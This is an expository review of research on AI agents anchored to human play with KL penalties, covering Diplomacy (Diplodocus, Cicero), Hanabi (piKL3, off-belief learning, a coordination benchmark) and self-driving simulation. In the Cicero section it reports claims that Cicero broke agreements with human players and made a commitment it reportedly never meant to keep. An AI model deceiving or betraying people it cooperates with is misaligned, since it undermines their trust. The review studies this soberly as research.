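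The mixture also allows better for serious mistakes, which a model with a single λ of 0.01 practically rules out even though some people would make them. Suppose the clone gives two orders the same probability, but one is worse by 0.02 in expected score. A player with a λ of 0.01 chooses the worse order 12 per cent of the time, and an equal mixture of players with λ at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 chooses it 14 per cent of the time. If the order is worse by 0.1, the figures are 0.005 per cent and 7 per cent.

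After the search, the agent chooses its own orders with a low λ, whatever it assumed about the other players. Its behaviour depends on both settings. Suppose an ally will attack from either the north or the south, and the agent can support only one attack. The clone predicts a 90 per cent chance that the ally will attack from the north, and the same chance that a person in the agent's position would support that attack.

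If everyone has a very high λ, the agent copies people, and its support matches the attack 82 per cent of the time. If the others have a very high λ and the agent's is zero, it plays a best response to the clone, so it always supports the north and is right 90 per cent of the time. If everyone's λ is zero, the search finds an equilibrium that doesn't depend on human habits. In that equilibrium both players could choose the south, but supporting the south would succeed only 10 per cent of the time with a human ally. Diplodocus lies between these extremes, with a low λ for itself and a range of values for everyone else.

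| Stage | λ for the simulated players | λ for the agent's own orders |
|---|---|---|
| Training, Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 or 0.1 | drawn from the same two values |
| Training, Diplodocus-High | 0.01 or 0.1 | drawn from the same two values |
| First turn of a test game | 0.01, 0.032, 0.1 or 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Later turns of a test game | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.0001 |

"Low" and "High" thus refer only to training, and both agents use the same weights in real games. The weights are higher on the first turn so that the agent varies its openings more, as people do. On a scale where outright victory is worth 1, λ = 0.0001 means that an order people give 1,000 times less often than another needs an expected score only 0.0007 higher for the agent to choose it equally often. The anchor therefore has little effect on the agent's choice of its own orders unless their expected scores are nearly equal.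 Most of its influence comes through the predictions of what other players will do and through the trained networks.

### What the regret guarantee covers

Bakhtin and colleagues prove that DiL-piKL, like piKL-Hedge, has limited regret, which is a player's total shortfall against the best single policy after subtracting the penalty. The limit holds separately for each λ the player might draw. After T rounds, regret is at most

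(W²/4) · min( 2 log T / λ, ηT ) + (log n) / η + λ · KL(uniform ‖ τ)

W is the largest possible reward or loss in absolute terms, n is the number of actions, η is a learning rate, and κ equals 1/(ηt) in round t. The last term is a constant that measures how far the anchor is from giving every action the same probability. The paper's statement of the theorem appears to be missing a minus sign in this term, so the version here follows the proof.

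For a fixed λ and η, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, as in piKL-Hedge. When λ is so small that 2 log T / λ exceeds the other term in the minimum, that other term sets the bound. Setting η in proportion to 1/√T then limits the growth of regret to √T. This analysis holds for any learning rate, unlike the earlier one of piKL-Hedge.

The guarantee is too weak to be of much use for a real turn of Diplomacy. During training, the search ran 256 rounds with up to 50 candidate actions per player. Even with the most favourable η, the bound for a very small λ is about 0.12 per round, almost as much as an equal share of the score. The theorem shows that the method is sound if it runs long enough, but whether 256 rounds are enough has to be tested.

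A second theorem shows that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game use DiL-piKL, their policies converge to the unique equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. Like the corresponding result for piKL-Hedge, it doesn't extend to Diplomacy.

### Self-play with the human anchor in place

In RL-DiL-piKL, the full training method, Bakhtin and colleagues first cloned play from about 46,000 online games, using only the orders of players in the top half of the ratings. The cloned policy was both the starting point for the proposal network and the fixed anchor. The value network also started from human games.

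On each turn of a self-play game, the proposal network suggests candidate orders for all seven players, and DiL-piKL searches among them. The value network then moves its estimate for the current position toward

r + γ · Σ σ(a) · V(s_a)

where r is any reward received, γ is a discount factor, σ(a) is the probability the search gives to the combined orders a of all the players, and V(s_a) is the estimated value of the position they lead to. The proposal network learns to predict the policy of a player with a randomly drawn λ, so it suggests human-like orders as well as more calculated ones. Each simulated player also acts with a random λ. The networks therefore gain experience of positions that arise from both kinds of play.

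A value network trained with penalised self-play evaluates some positions differently from one trained on clones. Some positions in Diplomacy are safe only if a player keeps giving exactly the right defensive orders. A network trained on clones undervalues these positions because its estimates are based on play in which the defence sooner or later fails. With penalised self-play, the estimates are based on players who mostly follow human habits but make fewer blunders.

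A separate test suggests that the training matters more than the search. Searching with DiL-piKL instead of ordinary Hedge barely improved results when the networks were trained only on human games, but it produced a large gain when they were trained with RL-DiL-piKL.

Diplodocus-High's proposal network had learned to predict players with λ at 0.01 or 0.1, so its high accuracy in the training curves shows that the agent still had a good model of people after self-play. This accuracy does not measure how human-like the agent's own orders were at λ = 0.0001, because the researchers calculated it from the network's predictions without the search.

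### Results against other agents

Bakhtin and colleagues next tested each agent in a mixed population. They ran about 1,000 games per test, filling all seven seats in each game at random from the tested agent and eight others. BRBot is an approximate best response to the clone, trained as one player with no penalty while the other six followed the clone.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
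| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| DNVI with candidates from the clone | 20% |
| BRBot | 18% |
| DNVI | 15% |
| HedgeBot | 14% |
| DORA | 13% |

Each score has a standard error of 1 point, so the lead of the two Diplodocus agents is clear. All seven agents had the same network architecture. Starting from human play raised the score only about 2 points above DORA's, much less than the 13 or 14 points by which the Diplodocus agents beat ordinary DNVI.

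However, the population was a stand-in for human players, and it may have favoured Diplodocus. Five of the eight other agents also used DiL-piKL, and one of those five had been trained by self-play with a human anchor too. An agent that plans as if others follow this kind of policy should do well among them, even if real people behave somewhat differently.

### A tournament with 62 people

The researchers therefore ran a tournament of 200 games, each with six people and one of four agents. Each agent played 50 games. Sixty-two people took part, from beginners to experts. All players were anonymous, and the participants knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion.

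| Agent | Average score | Elo rating | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

The ranking covers the 39 people and four agents that played at least five games. The margins are one standard error. The Elo ratings also account for the strength of the opposition and the country each player was assigned. Two people had higher average scores than both Diplodocus agents, but one had played only two games and the other only one.

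The Diplodocus agents together averaged 13.5 points more than DORA, a convincing gap of more than three standard errors. BRBot also beat DORA by 10 points, about two standard errors. DORA was superhuman in the two-player game, so its mediocre result here supports the view that agents trained by self-play without human data can fail to learn what matters in a game with human allies.

The comparison between Diplodocus and BRBot is much less certain. Diplodocus-High's lead of 4 points is smaller than its standard error of 5.7. Each agent would have needed about 400 games for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the tournament does not clearly separate the two, or prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The agents ranked in the same order in the population test, though, where the gap was far larger than the margin of error.

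DNVI did not play in the tournament, so the evidence that a human starting point fails without a penalty comes from human-like agents and recorded games, not from live people.

The contractor who ran the tournament games also mistakenly ended too many of the first 80 or so between 1909 and 1911 on the game's calendar. Each game was supposed to end at a random time between 1909 and a few years later, and both the agents and the people had prepared for the same end-date probabilities. An early finish favours players who grab territory quickly over those who build a position slowly, but it is hard to say which agents gained. The researchers corrected the problem as soon as they found it.

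### What the experts thought of the agents

Scores can't show whether an agent was a good ally, so the researchers asked three expert players to study its games. Each expert received seven games from each of the four agents, one played as each country, with the names and dates removed. No two experts saw the same games.

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent | Low | High | Low |
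| Most human-like agent | High | High | Low |
| Agent they would most like to work with | Low | High | Low |

All three experts preferred a Diplodocus agent on every question, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another called it very weak. Expert 1 thought Diplodocus-High made little effort to cooperate, while Expert 3 thought it cooperated well but often tried to win over a neighbour who was attacking it. With only seven games per agent, each expert may have seen different behaviour from the same policy.

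The experts agreed much more about DORA. They said that it started conflicts with too many neighbours and misjudged how people would react. One expert noticed that it kept playing as if Russia would not attack, and seemed not to account for people holding grudges.

The experts' comments on BRBot may be the best evidence of how it differs from Diplodocus when playing with people. BRBot constantly gave support orders to signal friendship, often to every neighbour at once, and many of the orders made no sense. One expert pointed out that offering friendship to everybody is the same as offering it to nobody. Two of the three rated its cooperation as poor. BRBot may have overfitted to quirks in how the clone reacts to support. Bakhtin and colleagues expected their mixed population to reduce such overfitting, but they did not test whether overfitting caused these orders.

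### Cicero and the addition of conversation

Cicero, which Meta built for the full game of Diplomacy, including its private negotiations, combines a language model with the same kind of planning as Diplodocus. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how conversation affects this planning through the anchor. The clone predicts a player's orders from the board and the player's messages with Cicero, so the anchor changes whenever somebody makes a promise or a threat.

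In one of the researchers' examples, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an English retreat with 85 per cent probability and begins to withdraw. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90 per cent probability and stays to defend. If England accepts on condition that Cicero abandon two key positions, Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

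Cicero's planning uses the penalty, rather than a separate lie detector, to weigh what people usually do after such a message against what the player could gain by doing something else. Suppose the clone gives a 90 per cent chance that an ally will keep a promise, and breaking it would raise the ally's expected score by 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the predicted chance of betrayal is 15 per cent, and with λ at 0.01 it is 94 per cent. Cicero therefore relies less on a promise when the player would gain more by breaking it, particularly if the player calculates carefully, which a low λ represents.

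Private conversations create a further difficulty, because Austria can't react to a plan that only Italy and Cicero have discussed. Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL separately with each of the other six players, using only the conversation it has had with that player. It then samples 1,000 combinations of the others' orders and reweights them to allow for deals they may have made among themselves. Finally it picks the orders a that maximise

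u(a) + λ · log τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected score against those combinations and λ is 0.003. An agent that plays a for certain has a reverse KL of −log τ(a), so this is the same penalty as before. The weight is smaller than the ones Cicero uses to predict other people, which gives it some freedom to depart from human habits itself.

Training the value network raised a practical problem, since simulating conversations in every self-play game would have been far too expensive. The researchers left out the messages and used a joint anchor, which gives a probability to each combination of all seven players' orders. In human games, Germany often supports exactly the province that France is attacking, because the two have talked. The joint anchor reproduces this coordination without the talk. In each round of the search, a combination a has probability

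π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ )

where the sum runs over the players.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that an AI was in their games. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, which placed it in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five games. It also won a tournament with 21 participants.

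The paper compares Cicero's score with its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent. Scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so the opponents' average follows from Cicero's. An equal share is a more natural comparison, and Cicero earned about 1.8 times that. This is strong evidence that it can win among people who treat it as another person. But the researchers entered only the complete system, so the league results do not show how much of its success came from conversation or from the human anchor.

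### How much of Cicero's success came from cooperation

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's tactics from its diplomacy. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero. Four copies were silent, and the other three could send messages, which were either normal conversation, only statements about game actions, or random messages from old human games.

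The content of the messages made little difference. Statements about game actions worked best, but they added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. This is good evidence that Cicero doesn't need meaningful conversation to do well among its own copies, but those copies share a planning method and habits, so they may have less to gain from talking than people do.

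The researchers then ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20 of them. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. A fairer comparison is between people and Cicero playing the same country. Cicero averaged more supply centres at the end of the game with all seven countries, ranging from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

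To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned orders before the negotiations. They counted an attempt as successful when a player dropped a plan and followed someone else's suggestion. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 per cent. People succeeded in only 8.6 per cent of their attempts to persuade Cicero.

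Unlike the players in the 2022 league, these players knew that they might be talking to a machine. They became good at spotting Cicero, and by the end of a game their guesses had an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 means finding every copy of Cicero without any false accusations. They judged 14.4 per cent of its messages to be lies, against 7.1 per cent of other people's, and told more lies to it than to each other. Some may have ignored its suggestions because they suspected it was a bot, so the low rate of persuasion reflects this suspicion as well as how well Cicero argues.

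An agent can also cooperate without persuading anyone, by predicting where a neighbour will move and supporting that move. A human anchor should help with this kind of coordination, which the tournament without conversation tested more directly. Cicero's designers acknowledge that it considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders and did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

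This short horizon may also explain a dispute about Cicero's honesty. The Cicero paper describes the agent as largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke with. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that it broke agreements in the same games, including a non-aggression pact with Russia, and in one case made a commitment that the survey says it never intended to keep.

Cicero's messages depended on the orders it planned to give that turn, but it replanned after every message and always played its latest plan. When a message concerned future turns, the planned orders came from a model that imitates people, not from the search that would later choose Cicero's moves. A promise about the following year could therefore sound sincere but have no influence on Cicero's moves that year.

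Wongkamjan and colleagues estimate that Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of those to each other. Only about half of the broken commitments their software flagged were real, so the exact rates are unreliable. The software also checked only the current turn's orders, so it could miss a broken alliance, the kind of betrayal that *AI Deception* describes.

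## Hanabi agents as partners for human players

In Diplomacy, an agent can do well among people partly by being a better tactician than they are. Hanabi is a card game in which all the players share one score, so an agent does well only if its partners understand it. Playing Hanabi with people therefore tests more directly whether a human anchor helps with coordination.

### What a hint means

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a stack for each colour in order from 1 to 5 and earns a point for every card it adds, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own.

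On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of the team's eight hint tokens. A hint tells the partner which of their cards have a particular colour or number, and discarding a card recovers a token. The third wrong play ends the game, and in the main experiments below the team then scores zero.

Hint tokens are scarce, so experienced players read more into a hint than its literal meaning. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a partner who points out a green card. If the green 1 is on the table and no other green cards are visible, two of the nine remaining green cards are 2s, so the card has a 22 per cent chance of being playable. If the partners' convention is to name a colour only when the card is playable, the chance is 100 per cent.

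Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people rely on this kind of inference. For every card played in 425 online games, they calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. Plays by human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The games came from a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players probably infer less.

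Agents trained by self-play also give hints extra meanings that people can't guess. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions Hanabi agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable.

### Two earlier uses of human data

Lerer and Peysakhovich added an imitation loss on a few recorded actions to self-play. In their traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for the agents to learn to drive on the right side of the road. They also tested a simple language game, in which a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener. There are 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, and speakers and listeners from separate self-play runs failed to communicate.

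Cloning alone was enough to train a speaker, which only has to match goals to symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also has to move to the landmark. Self-play with the imitation loss produced good listeners from relatively few observations.

Their third game was a stag hunt. An agent earns 1 for reaching a plant, while both agents earn 5 if they reach a stag together. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting is a poor choice until the partner hunts too. Agents trained with a moderate amount of data from hunters often learned this better convention. Human-like data can help agents both find a reward and coordinate.

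The partners in all three games were trained agents, not people, and the method assumes that they have already reached an equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues dropped that assumption because people make mistakes. They trained a model to imitate human play, then trained an agent to be a best response to that model, with no penalty for behaving unlike people.

They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. For each of five kitchen layouts, they split about 16 recorded human games in half and trained a clone on each half. One clone was the agent's training partner, and the other was a human proxy for testing. Agents trained by self-play scored far lower with the proxy than with copies of themselves. The best response to the training clone did much better with the proxy than the self-play agents did.

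Carroll and colleagues then paired 60 people with one agent each. The best response outscored the self-play agents in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably partly because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In one layout, self-play agents kept going round the kitchen in a particular direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone could not adapt in this way, so tests with it made the self-play agents look worse than they were with people.

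### How a best response exploits a clone

A clone learns from situations that people reach when they play with each other. An agent trained with the clone by reinforcement learning reaches many other situations and keeps whatever actions raise the score, including ones that work only because the clone reacts strangely to them.

In Hanabi, an agent might try a hint that no person would give at that point. The clone's training data contains nothing like it, and the clone might happen to respond by playing its newest card. The agent can then learn to use the hint whenever that card is playable. This raises the score in training, but a human partner will misunderstand the hint or not know what it means. BRBot's meaningless support orders in Diplomacy may have had a similar cause.

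In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) suspected this problem in their own baseline, a plain best response to a clone. The clone averaged 19.72 points with a copy of itself, but the best response averaged 23.19 with the clone, about as high as their other agent scored with a much stronger partner. The high score is only weak evidence of overfitting, since a good player should also raise a weak partner's score.

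### The three steps of piKL3

Another agent, piKL3, uses a KL penalty toward human behaviour to build a better training partner, to train a best response to that partner, and to correct its choices during play.

The first step starts from a clone trained on about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena, whose players range from beginners to experts. To model stronger players as well, Hu and colleagues added the regularised search that Jacob and colleagues had developed. The player's own hand is hidden, so a neural network guesses possible hands. For each action a, the search simulates the rest of the game many times from these guesses, with both players following the human model. The average score is Q(a). The search then favours actions with a high value of

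Q(a) + λ · log τ(a)

where τ is the clone.

Each simulated player drew a penalty weight λ close to 1, 2, 5 or 10. The researchers generated 250,000 games this way, which took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors, and trained a new network to imitate the players. The network takes the approximate λ as an input, so it can imitate players of different strengths. Playing with a copy of itself, it averaged 21.81 points at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1. The penalty always pulled play toward the original clone, to stop the new model from drifting from human conventions.

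In the second step, Hu and colleagues trained a best response to this model by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. Here s includes everything the player has observed so far. After each action, the algorithm moves its estimate toward

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, γ is a discount factor and s′ is the player's next situation. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the next action a′ will be the one with the highest Q. In piKL3, a′ is instead the action that maximises

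Q(s′, a′) + λ · log τ(a′|s′)

The agent uses the same sum to choose its actions during training, apart from some random exploration. As in Cicero's choice of orders, the second term is a reverse KL penalty. However, the update does not subtract the penalty from the reward, so Q still estimates only points. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from choosing an unusual action now, but the agent doesn't avoid a line of play merely because it will require unusual actions later.

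The third step runs a search during real games. The search assumes the partner follows the human model from the first step, but its anchor is the trained best response instead of the clone.

| Step | Anchor | λ | Extra points needed to choose an action the anchor makes ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search to model people | Human clone | about 1 to 10 | 2.3 to 23 |
| Training the best response | Human clone | 0.1 | 0.23 |
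| Search during play | Trained best response | 2 | 4.6 |

The weight is small in the second step because the agent is no longer modelling people, and the anchor serves mainly to break near-ties. If people give one hint half the time and a strange one once in 10,000 turns, the strange hint's expected score must be 0.85 points higher before the agent chooses it. This rules out many tricks that score slightly better with the simulated partner but might not work with a person.

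In the third step the agent already has a good policy, but a person may lead it into a situation it never encountered in training, where it could choose a terrible move. Simulating a few turns is often enough to reveal such a mistake. For example, losing the last life with a score of 15 reduces the score to zero, and that loss easily outweighs the penalty in the table. When the differences between moves are smaller, the search's estimates may be less reliable than the policy, so a large λ makes the agent keep to the policy.

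The weights look much larger than those in Diplomacy partly because Hanabi scores go up to 25 and Diplomacy scores only up to 1. If Hanabi scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the training weight of 0.1 would be 0.004.

### Results with human partners

Hu and colleagues first recruited 56 testers, from newcomers to experts, who rated their own skill. Each played with a human expert, the plain best response and piKL3, in random order. All players were anonymous and could not chat, and the agents waited before moving so that they were harder to identify. The margins below are one standard error.

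| Testers | With human experts | With plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The difference between piKL3 and the plain best response was not significant. Across all 56 testers, piKL3 earned about 25 more points in total, 20 of them with the two newcomers.

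Both agents averaged more than the human experts, but piKL3's lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the games as independent. The experts were also at a disadvantage because many of them usually play with people they know and discuss strategy after games. When paired with other experts, who tend to know the same conventions, they averaged 23.14, well above either agent.

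Hu and colleagues thought piKL3 might do better with experts than the plain best response would, since it models stronger players and should make fewer serious mistakes. In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They earned $0.60 per point.

| | Plain best response | piKL3 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 | |
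| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 0.097 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% | 31.9% | 0.058 |

Hu and colleagues call these results strongly suggestive. The published standard errors match the p-values only if the tests were one-sided; two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.19 and 0.11. A gain of one point would matter at this level, since each further point is harder to earn, but the experiment leaves considerable doubt about whether piKL3 is better.

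Even if piKL3 is a better partner for people than the baseline, the KL penalty may not be the reason. Compared with the baseline, piKL3 had a stronger training partner, a penalty during reinforcement learning, and search during play. Hu and colleagues did not have the budget to test each part separately with people. The experiments therefore provide weak evidence for the combination and do not show how much the penalty in training contributed.

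### Coordinating without human data

Human data may not be necessary if training can avoid arbitrary conventions. One method, other-play, uses symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game that leave it unchanged. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate it with two strangers who must each pick one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two trained separately will agree only one time in nine. The sensible choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both identify.

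Other-play finds this solution by maximising

E[ J( π₁, φ(π₂) ) ]

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In Hanabi, this means training with a partner for whom the colours have been shuffled. A private code based on "red" then stops working, because the partner may see red as blue. In preliminary tests, other-play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did.

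The designer has to identify the symmetries, and some arbitrary conventions don't depend on them. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses part of this by learning a broader set of transformations than relabelling.

*Off-Belief Learning* instead trains an agent to interpret earlier moves as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, but to plan ahead as if everyone will play well. If π₀ is random, the hint "green" means only that the card is green. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on their literal meaning.

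This method leads to a single policy. At the last move of the game, the fixed assumption about the past determines the value of every action, and so determines the policy. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier move, back to the start. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same policy, apart from training errors. The agent averaged 20.92 points playing with a copy of itself without conventions, while the best self-play agents with search reach about 24.6.

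Researchers can repeat the process with the first policy as the new π₀. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner's earlier hints were meant to be useful, and each further level draws more inferences. Fukushima and colleagues found that plays at the first level failed 1.6 points less often than literal information predicted, and that this gap rose to 21.7 points at the fifth level. Agents can therefore learn to infer much more than hints literally say without training on human games, though their conventions may still differ from people's. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a related hierarchy of agents and also reports competitive results with a human-like bot.

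Fictitious co-play instead trains an agent as a best response to many self-play agents and to earlier versions of them, so the agent has to cope with different conventions and levels of skill.

The best argument for these methods is that people who have never met can often cooperate by sharing plain information and expecting a sensible response. An agent that does the same needs no large dataset and isn't tied to the habits of one website. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that piKL3's main limitation is the amount of data it needs, and suggest that training on BoardGameArena games may have made it less suited to experts, who mostly play elsewhere.

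The argument is weaker when players can't work out the convention from the rules. The rules don't show which side other drivers have chosen in the traffic game, or which of the 6,840 codes a partner uses in the language game. Hanabi is an intermediate case, because the literal content of a hint is useful even to players who share no conventions.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Studies of Hanabi used different human proxies and kept them private, which made their results hard to compare. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) set up a common test. Developers receive 3,079 human games, register their experiment in advance, and can then play 1,000 games with proxies that they access online but cannot download.

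The proxies themselves come from reinforcement learning with a human penalty. The researchers cloned 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players follow a shared set of strategies called the H-Group conventions. They then improved the clones through self-play, minimising

(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

where L is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and τ is the clone. This is a forward KL penalty.

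The clones predicted human actions accurately but were fragile in play. One two-player clone scored zero in 17.7 per cent of games with a copy of itself. Self-play with a KL penalty reduced this to 0.04 per cent, but also lowered the clone's accuracy in predicting human actions by 8 percentage points, to 63 per cent. The other two-player clone lost only 3 points of accuracy after the same training.

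Dizdarević and colleagues also varied the penalty alone, which the piKL3 study could not do. They started several two-player agents from the same clone and changed only λ.

| λ | Human prediction accuracy | Perfect games in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 4.9% |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 27.0% |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 31.3% |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 23.3% |

The clone's accuracy was 67.4 per cent. The agents with λ at 0 and 0.01 did better than the clone in self-play but coordinated poorly with it. Agents with a stronger penalty worked well with both the clone and one another. This is good evidence that the penalty itself preserves human conventions in Hanabi, although the test paired agents with other agents, not with people.

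A moderate penalty also made the agents stronger in self-play. It both helped training and kept the agents compatible with people's conventions, so a higher self-play score alone would not show which of these effects it had. Prediction kept improving as λ rose past the value that was best for strength.

The challenge's first leaderboard is the strongest evidence so far for methods that don't use human data. The scores below are averages from games with the human proxies.

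| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Small public set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with human penalty | Small public set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone | Small public set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
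| Best response to a clone | Full private set | 22.59 | 18.80 |

With only the public games, every two-player agent that used human data did worse than off-belief learning, which used none. With the full dataset, a best response to a clone beat off-belief learning by about 1.5 points. That agent had an advantage because its clone learned from the same games as the proxies. Even so, the results suggest that human data helps most when there is enough of it to train a good clone.

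The penalised self-play agent had a poor anchor, since the clone trained on the small public dataset predicted only 46 per cent of human actions in the two-player game. It also trained with copies of itself, while the best response trained with the clone. The self-play agent predicted human actions much better than the best response did, with a cross-entropy of 0.96 compared with 10.82, but it scored 6.65 points less as a partner.

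The ranking also depends on the partners. Hu and colleagues report that methods without human data score around 16 points with a clone similar to theirs, while piKL3 and the plain best response score around 23. The challenge's proxies rarely lose all their lives and follow the conventions of a more specialised community, so they may be easier partners for off-belief learning. The leaderboard did not include piKL3, so there is no direct comparison between piKL3 and off-belief learning.

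Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested their proxies against live people, and say this would be the ultimate validation. The proxies can respond to what a partner did earlier in a game, but they don't learn from one game to the next as people can. The Overcooked study found that this kind of difference can change how large an agent's advantage appears.

### Other evidence from human players

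People can also cooperate well with agents that follow hand-written rules. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games between 228 people and three such agents. Two choose hints by reasoning about how the person will interpret them, while the third, Outer, gives informative hints without considering intent. Based on literal information alone, the cards people played had a 38 to 41 per cent chance of failure with all three agents. Their plays actually failed 34.4 per cent of the time with Outer, but as little as 14.4 per cent with the agents that reason about intent. The difference remained when the researchers compared games by the same person. Programmers who understand the game well enough can therefore build some human-like communication into an agent without a clone or a KL penalty.

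*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that training Overcooked agents with varied, imperfect partners led to fewer collisions with real people and smoother teamwork, as rated by the participants. Such ratings matter because the score doesn't capture everything people want from a partner. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 Hanabi study in which people preferred a rule-based agent to one trained by reinforcement learning, even though they scored similarly with both.

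## Driving agents that fit in with human traffic

In Hanabi, the rules define the score, so an agent that earns more points with people is a better partner. Driving has no agreed score, and researchers usually reward a simulated driver for reaching its destination without crashing or leaving the road. This reward omits much of what other road users expect, such as a comfortable following distance, a moderate speed and a willingness to give way. A human anchor can substitute for the missing parts, as well as select conventions.

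### Filling gaps in the reward

Suppose people choose action a with probability proportional to exp(R(a)/T), where R(a) is how good the action is by everything they care about, and T is how much their choices vary. A perfect clone then satisfies

log τ(a) = R(a)/T − constant

A reverse KL penalty amounts to an extra reward of λ log τ(a) for each action, plus an entropy bonus. Adding that reward to the simulator's own reward r(a) gives, up to a constant,

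r(a) + (λ/T) · R(a)

The agent therefore receives a scaled copy of people's own reward, including the terms the designer left out. If people brake gently 20 times as often as they brake hard in some situation, then at λ = 0.1 gentle braking earns about 0.3 more reward than hard braking, without anyone having to write a rule about braking.

This argument assumes that people's choices reflect what they value. But a policy cloned from their behaviour also picks up their bad habits and adds errors of its own. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that earlier work on games had access to the true reward and theirs did not. They say it is unclear whether a KL penalty can make up for the missing reward terms.

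### HR-PPO and half an hour of driving

The method, human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO), adds a forward KL penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Each training scene is nine seconds of traffic recorded by sensors on the vehicles of Waymo, a self-driving-car company. A simulated vehicle starts where a recorded one started, and earns a reward of 1 if it comes within two metres of where the recorded one ended up. The simulator removes any vehicle that crashes or leaves the road.

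Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned the driving of the Waymo car in 200 scenes, which is 30 minutes of data. They left out the surrounding vehicles because the sensors track them less accurately. They then trained agents by self-play in the same 200 scenes for 140 million steps, minimising

(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

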